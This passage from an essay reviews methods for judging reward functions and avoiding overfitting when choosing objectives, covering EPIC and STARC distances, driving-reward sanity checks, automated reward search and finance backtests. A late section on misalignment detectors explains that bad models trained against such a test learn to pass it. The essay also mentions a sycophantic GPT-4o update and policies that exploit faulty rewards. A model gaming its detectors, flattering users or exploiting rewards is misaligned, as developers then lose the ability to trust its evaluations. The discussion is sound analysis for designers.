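But the bound is very loose. If every reward is +1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, all returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200 anyway. With $K = 10$ and a distance of 0.01, which requires a correlation of 0.9998, the bound is still 160.

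The experiments are better evidence that the distance is useful. In one, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions from several kinds of data, measured their distance from the true reward function, and then trained agents on them in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the true return of those agents, and values closer to zero are better. "Random" coverage comes from an agent that moves at random, and "mixed" coverage also includes moves by an expert.

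| Reward function | Distance (random) | Distance (mixed) | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
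| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, reward functions with a small distance from the true reward produced agents with good returns, except for Mirage, which the researchers designed to defeat the method. Mirage equals the true reward almost everywhere but gives a higher reward near one remote spot than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage had a smaller measured distance than any learned reward function on random moves, yet agents trained on it performed terribly. Mixing expert and random moves revealed the problem because the expert moves led past the wall and the random ones then strayed from the goal. Held-out accuracy can similarly fail to reveal that a reward model overrates a rare feature. A distance reflects only the kinds of moves in the sample, so the designer has to guess which moves a trained agent will make.

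### Sound and complete distances

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make two main criticisms of EPIC in *STARC*. The first is that its regret bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards instead of with the gap between the best and worst policies. If the best policy in an environment earns 10.1 and the worst earns 10.0, the largest possible loss is 0.1, however big the individual rewards are.

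EPIC can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies identically. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 4 in one state and 0 in the other has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in both, so every policy has the same expected return under either reward function. EPIC's canonical form doesn't remove the difference between the two functions, so the distance between them is positive.

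Skalse and colleagues therefore define two properties that a good distance $d$ should have. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $\Delta_1$ be the gap between the best and worst values of $J_1$. The distance is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\Delta_1\, d(r_1,r_2).$$

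If a distance is sound, a small value means that no policy change that looks like an improvement under $r_2$ can do much harm under $r_1$. This holds for every pair of policies, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy. The distance is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that some pair of policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$ has a loss of at least $L\,\Delta_1\, d(r_1,r_2)$. A large distance then means that some apparent improvement would do real harm. EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense.

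Their replacement is a family of distances called STARC metrics. One version canonicalises a reward function with

$$c(r)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is now a state that the action can actually lead to, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, can expect from state $s$. Averaging over $S'$ removes differences like the one between paying 4 or 0 and always paying 2. The method then divides each result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two are.

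All STARC metrics are sound and complete when the numbers of states and actions are finite, and any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. Unlike EPIC, a STARC distance is specific to one environment's dynamics, so a designer would have to measure it again if the environment changed.

In a test with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the closest STARC equivalent. The results were less convincing in a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance by sampling. The distance between the true reward function and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. Sampling noise can only increase this estimate. The method still ranked the candidates in the expected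 order, with the shaped version closest and the negative of the true reward furthest away. But a designer who got 0.9 for a single candidate couldn't tell whether it was equivalent to the true reward or seriously wrong.

### Comparing candidates without the true reward

Designers rarely have the true reward function outside benchmarks, so they usually cannot measure a candidate's distance from it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing candidates with one another instead. They argue that if reward models trained with different methods or data form clusters, the larger clusters are more likely to be right.

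Agreement between candidate reward functions is weak evidence that they are correct if they share a source of error, such as ratings from people who like flattery. Disagreement is more informative because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality. If two candidates are 0.6 apart, at least one of them must be 0.3 or more away from the true reward function. The designer then knows before training that at least one candidate is wrong, but not which one to reject.

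### Sanity checks on driving rewards

People who can't write down the true reward function can often still say which of two outcomes is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) build on this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* with eight sanity checks, which they applied to 19 published papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of the papers in detail, often writing to their authors for missing information.

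| Problem to look for | Example from driving |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe reward shaping | Paying the car to stay in the centre of its lane |
| Wrong order of preference | A higher score for crashing than for staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | A higher score for driving than for parking, even with frequent crashes |
| Loopholes | Driving in circles to collect a reward for progress again and again |
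| Missing outcomes | No term for passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Changing the reward until the trained car drives well |
| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Looking for loopholes normally requires a trained agent, but designers can do all the other checks on paper.

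The preference check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. In the original paper on CARLA, a popular driving simulator, the reward was 1 for each metre of progress, 0.05 for each km/h of added speed, −0.00002 for total collision damage and −2 for ending up fully in the opposite lane. On a route of 1 km, Knox and colleagues calculate that a car that speeds up to 60 km/h and crashes after 500 metres earns

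$$500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501.$$

The parked car earns 0, and the penalty for a total collision cancels the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues could compare the scores for crashing and staying parked under nine reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher.

They tested the other two by finding the success rate at which driving and parking score equally. One was for a car crossing an intersection. A successful crossing earned 0.8, parking until time ran out earned −1 and a crash earned −10.1. The two options are equally good when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

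$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 0.83$. Training on this reward would therefore favour driving over parking even if the car crashed on nearly one crossing in six, or about once every 110 metres. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US. Even the strictest would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

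Some of these calculations depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, but the gaps are so large that other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the conclusion. A more serious objection is that an untrained agent facing a realistic crash penalty might learn never to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest using the realistic penalty in the true reward, but starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it as the car improves.

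Shaping was also common. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded a way of driving rather than its results. Eight of those 13 were studied in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed whether they were safe in the way potential-based shaping is.

The risk check also works for investments. Suppose a designer gives a retirement plan +1 for a comfortable income, 0 for the modest income that safe bonds would provide, and −2 for running out of money. An agent trained on this reward should accept up to a one-in-three chance of running out. The saver can judge whether that is acceptable without knowing how the agent works.

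### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score. A person ranks several trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's behaviour, or gambles between trajectories. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well this ranking agrees with the ranking by total reward:

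$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means complete reversal.

In their example, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A risky drive with a 10% chance of crashing earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward function ranks the risky drive above staying parked, but a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

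The coefficient doesn't require a true reward function. Scaling doesn't affect it, and neither does potential shaping as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. But the coefficient counts every disagreement equally. A reward function that misjudged only which of two safe drives was slightly smoother could also score 0.67, although it would be far less dangerous. The score also depends on which trajectories people rank, so a fault like Mirage would go unnoticed if none of those trajectories went near it.

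Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time and found the task easier. However, this was an easy test of the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure the researchers used to judge the trained agents, so it contained none of the errors or inconsistencies of a real person's ranking.

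A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's actual judgements of 148 pairs of videos from a game about landing a spacecraft. Of another 11 practitioners, six tuned the eight weights of a reward function with the coefficient and five without it. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when trained on reward functions tuned with the coefficient, compared with 20% for those tuned without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the standard error was about 20 percentage points in each group.

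Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also built a smooth version, Soft-TAC, that a computer can maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big].$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score reacts to a difference in total reward. Because the function levels off, pairs that the model gets badly wrong have little influence on training. Under the standard loss for preference data, such pairs have a large influence, even if the person made a mistake.

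In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, agents trained on a fast-driving reward learned with the Soft-TAC loss had an average lap time of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for the standard loss and 276.0 for the default reward. In three simpler tasks, agents trained with the two losses did not perform significantly differently, and in two of those tasks both did far worse than agents trained on the true reward. Once the coefficient has been used to train a reward, it is no longer an independent check on that reward.

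### Inverse reward design

The methods described so far help a designer find and correct faults in a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that some faults will remain. It proposes that an agent treat the written reward function as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in light of the setting the designer wrote it for.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as how many steps it spends on grass. Reward is a weighted sum of these features, with true weights $w^*$ and written weights $\tilde w$. The method assumes that the designer had a training environment $\tilde M$ in mind and tended to choose weights that lead to good behaviour there:

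$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big),$$

where the average is over the trajectories of an agent that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of any candidate $w$ for the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

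$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written reward, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the agent that optimises $\tilde w$. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. Without it, the formula would favour weights that give all behaviour a high reward.

Suppose a designer tests a robot only on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Each step reduces the reward by 1. The robot can reach its target in 4 steps by crossing a lava cell or in 8 steps by going around. The written reward has no penalty for lava, but any lava weight would have led to the same behaviour during testing, so the missing penalty is not evidence of what the designer wants. If the plausible weights are spread evenly from −10 to +10, crossing gives a total reward between −14 and +6, while the detour always gives −8.

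A robot that takes the written reward literally will cross the lava, because that route scores −4 and the detour scores −8. A robot that averages over the plausible weights will also cross it, because their average is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

They tested this in a simulated grid world with training maps of dirt and grass and test maps in which 5% of the cells were lava. The robot that used the inference largely avoided the lava, unlike one that followed the written reward. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for all terrain in training but conflicting readings for lava. The robot chose a target that both sensors identified as a target. The method also helped when the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and the designer had never defined a feature for lava. It worked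 less well when a classifier had first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer weights on the raw measurements from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of those measurements.

The inference depends on strong assumptions. The robot must know which environments the designer considered, a weighted sum of its features must be able to express the true reward, and the designer's errors must be random rather than systematic. A team that consistently overvalued flattery, for example, would violate the last assumption even in the setting it had tested.

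Errors in such assumptions may have serious consequences. In one of their approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as a set of demonstrations and infer the true reward from them. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a STARC distance scaled from 0 to 1. They prove that if the observer's assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 is guaranteed for the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one.

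This is because behaviour reveals rewards only up to potential shaping, and shaping that is harmless at one discount factor may not be at another. If the halfway point in the earlier example has a potential of 500 instead of 5, walking to the goal is still worth 9 with a discount factor of 0.9. With 0.95, the same shaped rewards make the walk worth 450 − 0.95 × 490 = −15.5, so the robot should never set out. This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible reward functions might rule out such cases, provided that the set still includes the true reward.

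Even when the inference is right, a robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold that the designer never mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots to need to ask the designer about such cases.

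## Searching over objectives without overfitting the choice

A designer who finds a fault in a reward function usually changes it, trains another agent and looks again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. This adds a second level of fitting. Training adjusts the agent's parameters to the reward, and the designer adjusts the reward until the trained agent does well by some other standard, such as its success rate.

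*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes this outer search as

$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(r))\big],$$

where $A(r)$ is the policy that training produces under the reward function $r$, and $F$ is the score that the designer gives this policy.

The outer search can overfit too. Suppose a designer tries 20 reward functions, each of which produces agents that succeed half the time. If the designer measures each success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the highest measured rate will be about 59%. The chosen reward function may also work only with the algorithm the designer happened to use. Further testing can reveal both problems, but not whether $F$ is a good measure of what the designer wants. If $F$ is a poor measure, a more thorough search may only find better ways to exploit it.

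### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied the outer search with a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent spends not hungry. A reward function for the game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

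The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by the true objective. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation was 0.07, so a reward function's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in the other. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11. Each ranking used only ten agents per reward function, so noise probably lowered these correlations. But the most extreme differences persisted in 1,000 further runs. One reward function led to between 2.5 and 10 hunger-free steps per game with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 43 and 51 with 0.8.

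Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 hand-written reward functions, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. This is also a problem for research that compares algorithms. If a team tunes a reward function with its own algorithm and then tests another algorithm on the same reward function, the other algorithm may perform worse because of the tuning.

### Thirty experts

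The hand-written reward functions came from 30 people, 17 of them PhD students, at four US research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a bonus for the ten best agents. Each person tried 4.1 reward functions on average.

Booth and colleagues then used three standard algorithms to test every reward function each participant had tried. They counted a final choice as overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, a reward function the participant had discarded produced at least four more hunger-free steps per game. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried more than one reward function and whose final choice was valid at least in the easier layouts. One participant had discarded a reward function that produced 28 hunger-free steps per game with one of the algorithms, and submitted one that produced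 0.2.

The 68% figure depends on a broad definition of overfitting. Because the test used three algorithms, someone who discarded three reward functions had nine chances to count as having overfitted. Participants were also trying to do well with their own algorithm, not with the three in the test. The result is better evidence that reward functions don't transfer between algorithms than that participants chose badly.

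The other main finding doesn't have this problem. Of the participants, 53% submitted an invalid reward function, meaning that in some layouts even an agent that maximized it perfectly would have done worse on the true objective than an agent trained on the true objective. Most of these reward functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

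The usual cause was that people rated how good each situation was, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. That order looks sensible. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty. A round trip then earns roughly

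$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7$$

over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water and never eating earns 0.3 per step, so that is the optimal policy. About 83% of participants reasoned in terms of how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

### Automated reward design

Language models can now do the trial and error. In a typical system, a model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Most searches trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds.

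Two of the researchers also watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. The table shows the rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores.

| Group of tasks | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Meta-World (a robot arm moves objects) | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple bodies move or balance) | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot helps a patient) | 0.36 |
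| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 0.26 |

For HumanoidBench, the raters watched 67 learned policies. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward function supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two policies that the researchers wrote by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned similar rewards, so the fault lies in the reference reward and not only in the search. In one Assistax task, a policy that scored well on the reference reward at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

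The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. On the clips they both saw, they agreed well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). The 0.26 for HumanoidBench is also hard to interpret, because the raters gave nearly every clip a very low mark, which leaves little variation to correlate. The hopping and rocking policies are more convincing evidence, since anyone can see that they aren't walking.

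Some of the methods don't use the benchmark score and instead rely on a vision-language model to judge the videos. For low-scoring policies, this judge was about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters were. For high-scoring ones, its average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search keeps the policies that the judge rates highest, so it tends to choose among policies for which the judge is least reliable.

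The researchers also searched over search methods. They tried 24 versions of one method on four tasks, kept the best and created a second variant from it. These two ranked first and second among all the methods, and still did when the researchers left out every task used in development, which is good evidence that the result was not luck. But the new methods had the same trouble with naturalness as the old ones, because the held-out tasks also used benchmark scores. Revision also did not bring the reward functions closer to the reference reward. On Meta-World, their EPIC distance from it fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

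### The best of many worthless strategies

Investors search in a similar way with backtests, which simulate how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. An analyst might test the rule of buying a share whenever its average price over the last $m$ days is above its average over the last $n$ days, trying many values of $m$ and $n$.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the winner will look if every strategy is worthless. With $y$ years of data, the estimated annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{y}$. The best of $N$ independent strategies therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of about

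$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\Big[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution and $c$ is about 0.577.

| Strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

The US stock market's Sharpe ratio has been around 0.4, so ten attempts on one year of data are enough to find a worthless strategy that looks far better than the market. A simpler upper limit on the expected best ratio from $N$ attempts on $y$ years of data is $\sqrt{2\ln N / y}$. The best ratio therefore rises slowly with more attempts and falls fairly quickly with more years of data. With five years of data, an analyst who tries 45 independent strategies should expect the best one to reach a Sharpe ratio of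 1 by chance.

Held-out data help only if the analyst uses them once. Suppose an analyst tests worthless strategies on the same held-out data until one passes, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that one passes within 20 attempts is 64%. Bailey and colleagues object that the hold-out method does not account for the number of attempts made before the success.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence after a longer search. *Backtesting* converts a strategy's Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio and raises the required t-ratio as the number of tests grows. A t-ratio of 2 is roughly significant at the 5% level for a single test. With 100 tests, the simplest correction divides the 5% by 100, which requires a t-ratio of about 3.5.

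### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the search and for returns that aren't normally distributed. Let $\hat S$ be the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, $T$ the number of periods, $g_3$ the skewness of its returns (negative if large losses are more common than large gains) and $g_4$ their kurtosis. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

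$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat S - S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g_3 \hat S + \frac{g_4-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right).$$

The threshold $S_0$ is the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of $N$ worthless strategies. It equals the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all attempts, multiplied by the expression in large brackets in the previous formula. The result is roughly the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of only $S_0$ would have done worse than the winner.

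For example, suppose the winning strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of monthly data, and the ratios of all the attempts vary as much as those of worthless strategies would. If returns are normally distributed, the same backtest has a deflated ratio of 95% after 10 attempts, 78% after 100 and 54% after 1,000. If the returns had a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the figure for 100 attempts would fall to 71%.

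The main practical difficulty is estimating $N$. CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, lists the number of independent trials and the variance of their Sharpe ratios among the inputs. Two moving-average rules that differ by one day are nearly the same trial, so the analyst has to estimate how many independent trials the search included. According to Bailey and colleagues, analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, and an outsider can't do the calculation without that number.

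### One forecasting method in 19,440 versions

Researchers can also run every reasonable version of a method and report all the results. *The Devil in the Details* (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2025) does this for the "pockets of predictability" method. Farmer and colleagues, who developed the method, argue that the US stock market is mostly unpredictable but has short periods when simple variables forecast its returns, and that investors can recognise these periods as they happen.

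The method requires nine seemingly minor decisions, such as where to cap extreme forecasts and how many days a pocket must last. Combining the plausible options gives 19,440 versions of the method. The table shows how two changes, each made separately, affect one of the original strategies.

| Version | Alpha per year |
| --- | --- |
| As published in 2024 | 4.51% |
| With a time trend when identifying pockets | 1.65% |
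| With forecasts pulled towards the historical average instead of zero | 1.05% |

Most versions failed to beat a forecast of the historical average at the 5% significance level. The published version was in the far tail of the results, and in the top 1% for some combined forecasts.

This doesn't prove that its inventors overfitted, since a well-designed method should also beat most variations on it. But they had used both of the alternatives in the table in earlier work, so those are hard to dismiss as unreasonable. They had also described the time trend as unimportant to their results. The typical alpha across the versions was close to zero from 1990 to 2016, which also suggests overfitting. Cakici and colleagues can't say how much of that decline is due to overfitting, because many other forecasting methods also stopped working as markets became more efficient.

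All these corrections address luck in the search, but they don't fix an objective that measures the wrong thing. For example, a manager can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio by selling options. The resulting ratio can be high for reasons other than chance, so it may remain high after any adjustment for the number of trials.

### Signals that predict generalisation but don't select models

When validation data differ from the cases a model will face in use, designers may look for another signal to help them choose a model. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested one such signal on biology problems, such as predicting how well variants of a protein work. They trained 48 neural networks at a time and computed a quantity from each network's internal activity. On most tasks, networks with a lower value had a smaller generalisation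 gap (the loss in use minus the loss in training).

Choosing the model with the smallest gap between training loss and loss in use can select the wrong model, even if the gap is measured perfectly. Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3, and another has a training loss of 0.6 and a gap of 0.1. The second has the smaller gap, but its loss in use is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the first.

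On the molecular tasks, where validation loss still ranked the networks reasonably well, choosing by the signal did about as well as choosing by validation loss. On one protein task, where validation loss was no longer informative, adding the signal to it made the choice significantly worse. On another protein task, the signal chose a network with lower squared error than validation loss did in all 20 repetitions, but the typical network it chose had 99.8% of its internal units switched off and predicted almost the same value for every protein. Such a network had a relatively low squared error because hardly any network did better than predicting the average, but it would not help a biologist decide which variants to test.

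Nagarsekar and colleagues preregistered the main version of their signal, so they couldn't switch to whichever version looked best. They added the check for inactive networks only after seeing the results, and reported the comparisons both with and without it. Designers who intend to use a proxy to choose between models should test it by making choices with it and looking at the outcomes, rather than relying on a correlation.

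### Fixing the yardstick before the search

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can tune the training reward as much as necessary but judges the results by the stated objective, which stays fixed. In Hungry Thirsty, the stated objective would count the steps on which the agent is not hungry. An agent that never left the water would score zero on it, whatever its training reward.

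To avoid overfitting the choice of objective, the designer has to write down what would count as failure before seeing any results. Someone saving for retirement might decide that the objective is the yearly income her savings will buy at 65, in today's prices. She might reject any proxy that treats Treasury bills as the safest asset, and any strategy with more than a 5% chance of an income below $30,000. If she sets the 5% only after seeing the backtests, she will be tempted to choose a limit that her favourite strategy meets.

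Bailey and colleagues describe a strict version of this, which its inventors called model sequestration. David Leinweber and a co-author presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, using data that didn't exist yet. Nobody could have tuned the strategy to those data, but six months of returns contain little information about its true Sharpe ratio.

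People also learn what they want by looking at results, so an objective that they can never revise may preserve an early mistake. The raters who watched a humanoid hop backwards, for example, learned something about the reference reward that they should act on. It is safer to allow revisions but count each one as a new attempt and test it on data or tasks not used to make it.

### Measures kept out of training

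A measure can be more useful if developers never train on it. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example. Suppose developers have many ideas for training an AI to behave as they intend, each with a 10% chance of working. They also have a test that 90% of good models pass and 90% of bad models fail. However, a small change is enough to make a bad model pass.

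If the developers train on the test, bad models will probably learn to pass it, and the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%. If they instead train without the test and discard every model that fails, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

Rejection is also a weak form of selection. On average 18% of models pass, so keeping only those gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.18)$, or 1.7 nats, from the unfiltered distribution. This is about the same as picking the best of 14 samples. The developers would need between five and six training runs on average to find a model that passes.

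The advantage of holding the test back depends on how many models are good and how much more likely good ones are to pass. If 1% of models are good and they are twice as likely to pass, rejecting the models that fail raises the chance of getting a good one to only about 2%. The ideas may also succeed or fail together, in which case repeated attempts achieve little. Training on the test could be better if it changes the models themselves. If it made 60% of them good, the developers would do better than the 50% they get by holding the test back, even if the test became useless.

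The benefit also shrinks if developers use each failure to decide what to try next, because the test then becomes part of the search. A sensible compromise is to train on some measures, use others to choose between candidates, and save at least one for the final decision. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update lacked this separation.

### Separate reviewers and written reasons

The people who build a model often have reasons to want it approved, and they are used to thinking in terms of the objective they chose. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency addressed this problem in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance to banks on model risk. SR 11-7 distinguished evaluating a model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data, from outcomes analysis, such as backtesting, which compares its output with what actually happened.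 It also included ongoing monitoring to check whether the model still worked as conditions changed.

Under this scheme, accurate forecasts don't make up for a poor design. Suppose a bank predicts which borrowers will miss a payment within a year and uses the predictions to price 20-year loans. Outcomes analysis might show that the one-year predictions are excellent, but people reviewing conceptual soundness should ask whether one year of payments is enough to judge risk over the other 19.

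SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. The expert testers of the GPT-4o update were independent but lacked the influence to stop its launch. Separate reviewers can still share a blind spot, particularly if everyone takes the model's purpose for granted.

Reviewers also need to know what the designers decided and why. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a Reward Report that records which kinds of feedback a system uses, which performance metrics its designers considered and why they thought the reward and the other parts of the specification were appropriate. It also states what will prompt the designers to update the report, such as an evaluation of the running system. Gilbert and colleagues want outside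 auditors to be able to check these choices and people to be able to contest them in court. Their reason is that many of the risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so a review of the system's behaviour alone comes too late.

For a video app that maximises watch time, for example, the report would have to explain why watch time is a reasonable stand-in for what viewers get out of the app. If it also listed the objectives the designers tried and rejected, with the results of each, reviewers could estimate how much of the chosen objective's performance was luck. They could also see whether the designers came up with their reasons for choosing it before or after they saw the results.
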